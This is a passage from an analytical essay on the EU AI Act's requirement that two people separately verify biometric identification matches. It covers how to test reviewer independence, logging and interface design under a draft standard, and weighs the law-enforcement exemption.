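Hiding the first person's answer stops the second from following it, but both can still be fooled by a lookalike. To catch that mistake, the casino needs evidence other than the two photographs. The ISO/IEC standard requires further confirmation, such as an identity document check, when confidence in a match is low. It also requires trained operators to judge whether the system's identifications are correct.

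Requiring a second reviewer also means that more true matches are missed. If each reviewer confirms only 67% of true matches, as in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, two independent reviewers will both confirm only 45%. More than half of the gamblers who had asked the casino to keep them out could then continue playing.

The Act does not define "separately". Under Recital 73, the two people may come from the same organisation and include the system's operator, and it could be enough to record their separate verifications automatically in the logs. AESIA treats the rule as a matter of governance and recommends a procedure to ensure two separate verifications. A log can show that two people confirmed a match at different times, but not whether the second one looked at the faces.

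### Testing the draft standard's clause

Clause 5.8 of the draft oversight standard covers this check. The tests in the table are the author's suggestions, based on the clause's five headings in DIN's contents list.

| Heading in clause 5.8 | Test of software or records | Test of people |
|---|---|---|
| Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs | Try to release a match with no confirmation, with one, or with two from the same account | None needed |
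| Review process and interface requirements | Check that both photographs appear at full quality | Compare error rates with different screen designs |
| Manual reviewer independence mechanisms | Check that neither reviewer can see the other's answer | Count the false matches that both accept |
| Documentation requirements | Compare the log with a known series of reviews | None needed |
| Manual reviewer competency requirements | Check that only people who have passed a test can confirm a match | Give each reviewer pairs with known answers |

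The first heading suggests a barrier built into the software, which is stronger than an instruction to wait. A good barrier has to limit what people can see as well as what they can click, because a guard who sees an unconfirmed match on his screen can approach the customer before anyone has reviewed it. The software should therefore show unconfirmed matches only to the reviewers. It still cannot stop a reviewer from telephoning the guard, or one employee from using a colleague's password, so the casino also needs rules for its staff.

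Documentation is also fairly easy to check. The Act requires these systems to log who verified each result, and CEN-CENELEC's companion draft on logging has a clause headed "Natural persons involved in review". A tester can run 50 reviews with known participants and see whether the right people appear in the log.

For the interface, the ISO/IEC standard recommends scores that operators can understand, so that they know how likely a false match is. But a high score could persuade a reviewer to accept a lookalike, so the provider should test whether reviewers make fewer errors when the score is hidden until they have answered.

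Testing whether the two reviewers are independent requires both a software test and a test with people. The software test can confirm that the first reviewer's answer stays hidden from the second, but not that the two make different mistakes. To measure that, the provider could give two reviewers the same 400 false matches. If each accepts 40 and their errors are independent, they should both accept about four of the same matches. If they work in separate rooms and both accept 13, the likely cause is that some matches are hard for both of them. If the number rises to 26 under the casino's normal procedure, the second reviewer is probably following the first. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of false matches get past both reviewers, the provider would have to test at least 299 and find that none did.

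Edakoth and colleagues' method can supply the cases. They ran each algorithm on photographs of about 2,000 consenting people whose identities they knew, and selected the most similar pairs of different people. The provider could do the same and add true matches to measure both kinds of error. But Edakoth and colleagues' collection was too small to provide false matches at settings stricter than one in a million, and a larger database would contain closer lookalikes. For checks during normal work, White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the lists that reviewers see. The casino would also need to insert known false matches, and make sure that no guard acted on them.

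If clause 5.8 required only the software tests, a provider that followed the cited standards and assessed itself could sell its system without anyone measuring whether reviewers catch false matches.

### What the exemption removes

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A law has to provide for the exemption, but the Act does not define "disproportionate" or require evidence. According to the ISO/IEC standard, the owner of a watchlist system is typically a law enforcement authority, so the exemption could cover many of the systems for which the rule matters most, including those where a false match can lead to an arrest.

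The rest of Article 14 continues to apply, so the police must still be able to oversee the system effectively and override its matches. But they no longer need two separate reviewers, or have to wait for both to confirm a match before acting. An assessor would then have to argue again about what "effectively" means. The wording also leaves unclear whether one person must still verify each match. Article 26 gives some protection when police search recordings after an event, by barring them from taking decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

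The better the two-person check would have worked, the more protection people lose without it. In the author's example, replacing two independent reviewers with one raises the number of false matches accepted from 10 to 100 in every 1,000. If the second reviewer would have followed the first reviewer half the time, the number rises only from 55 to 100.

Urgency is the best argument for the exemption. If a camera appears to recognise an armed attacker, people could die during the wait for a second reviewer, and the ISO/IEC standard allows staff in the field to assess such alerts directly. The argument is much weaker when detectives search last month's recordings for a burglar. A national law could limit the exemption to urgent alerts and still require a second reviewer for searches where an hour's delay does little harm.
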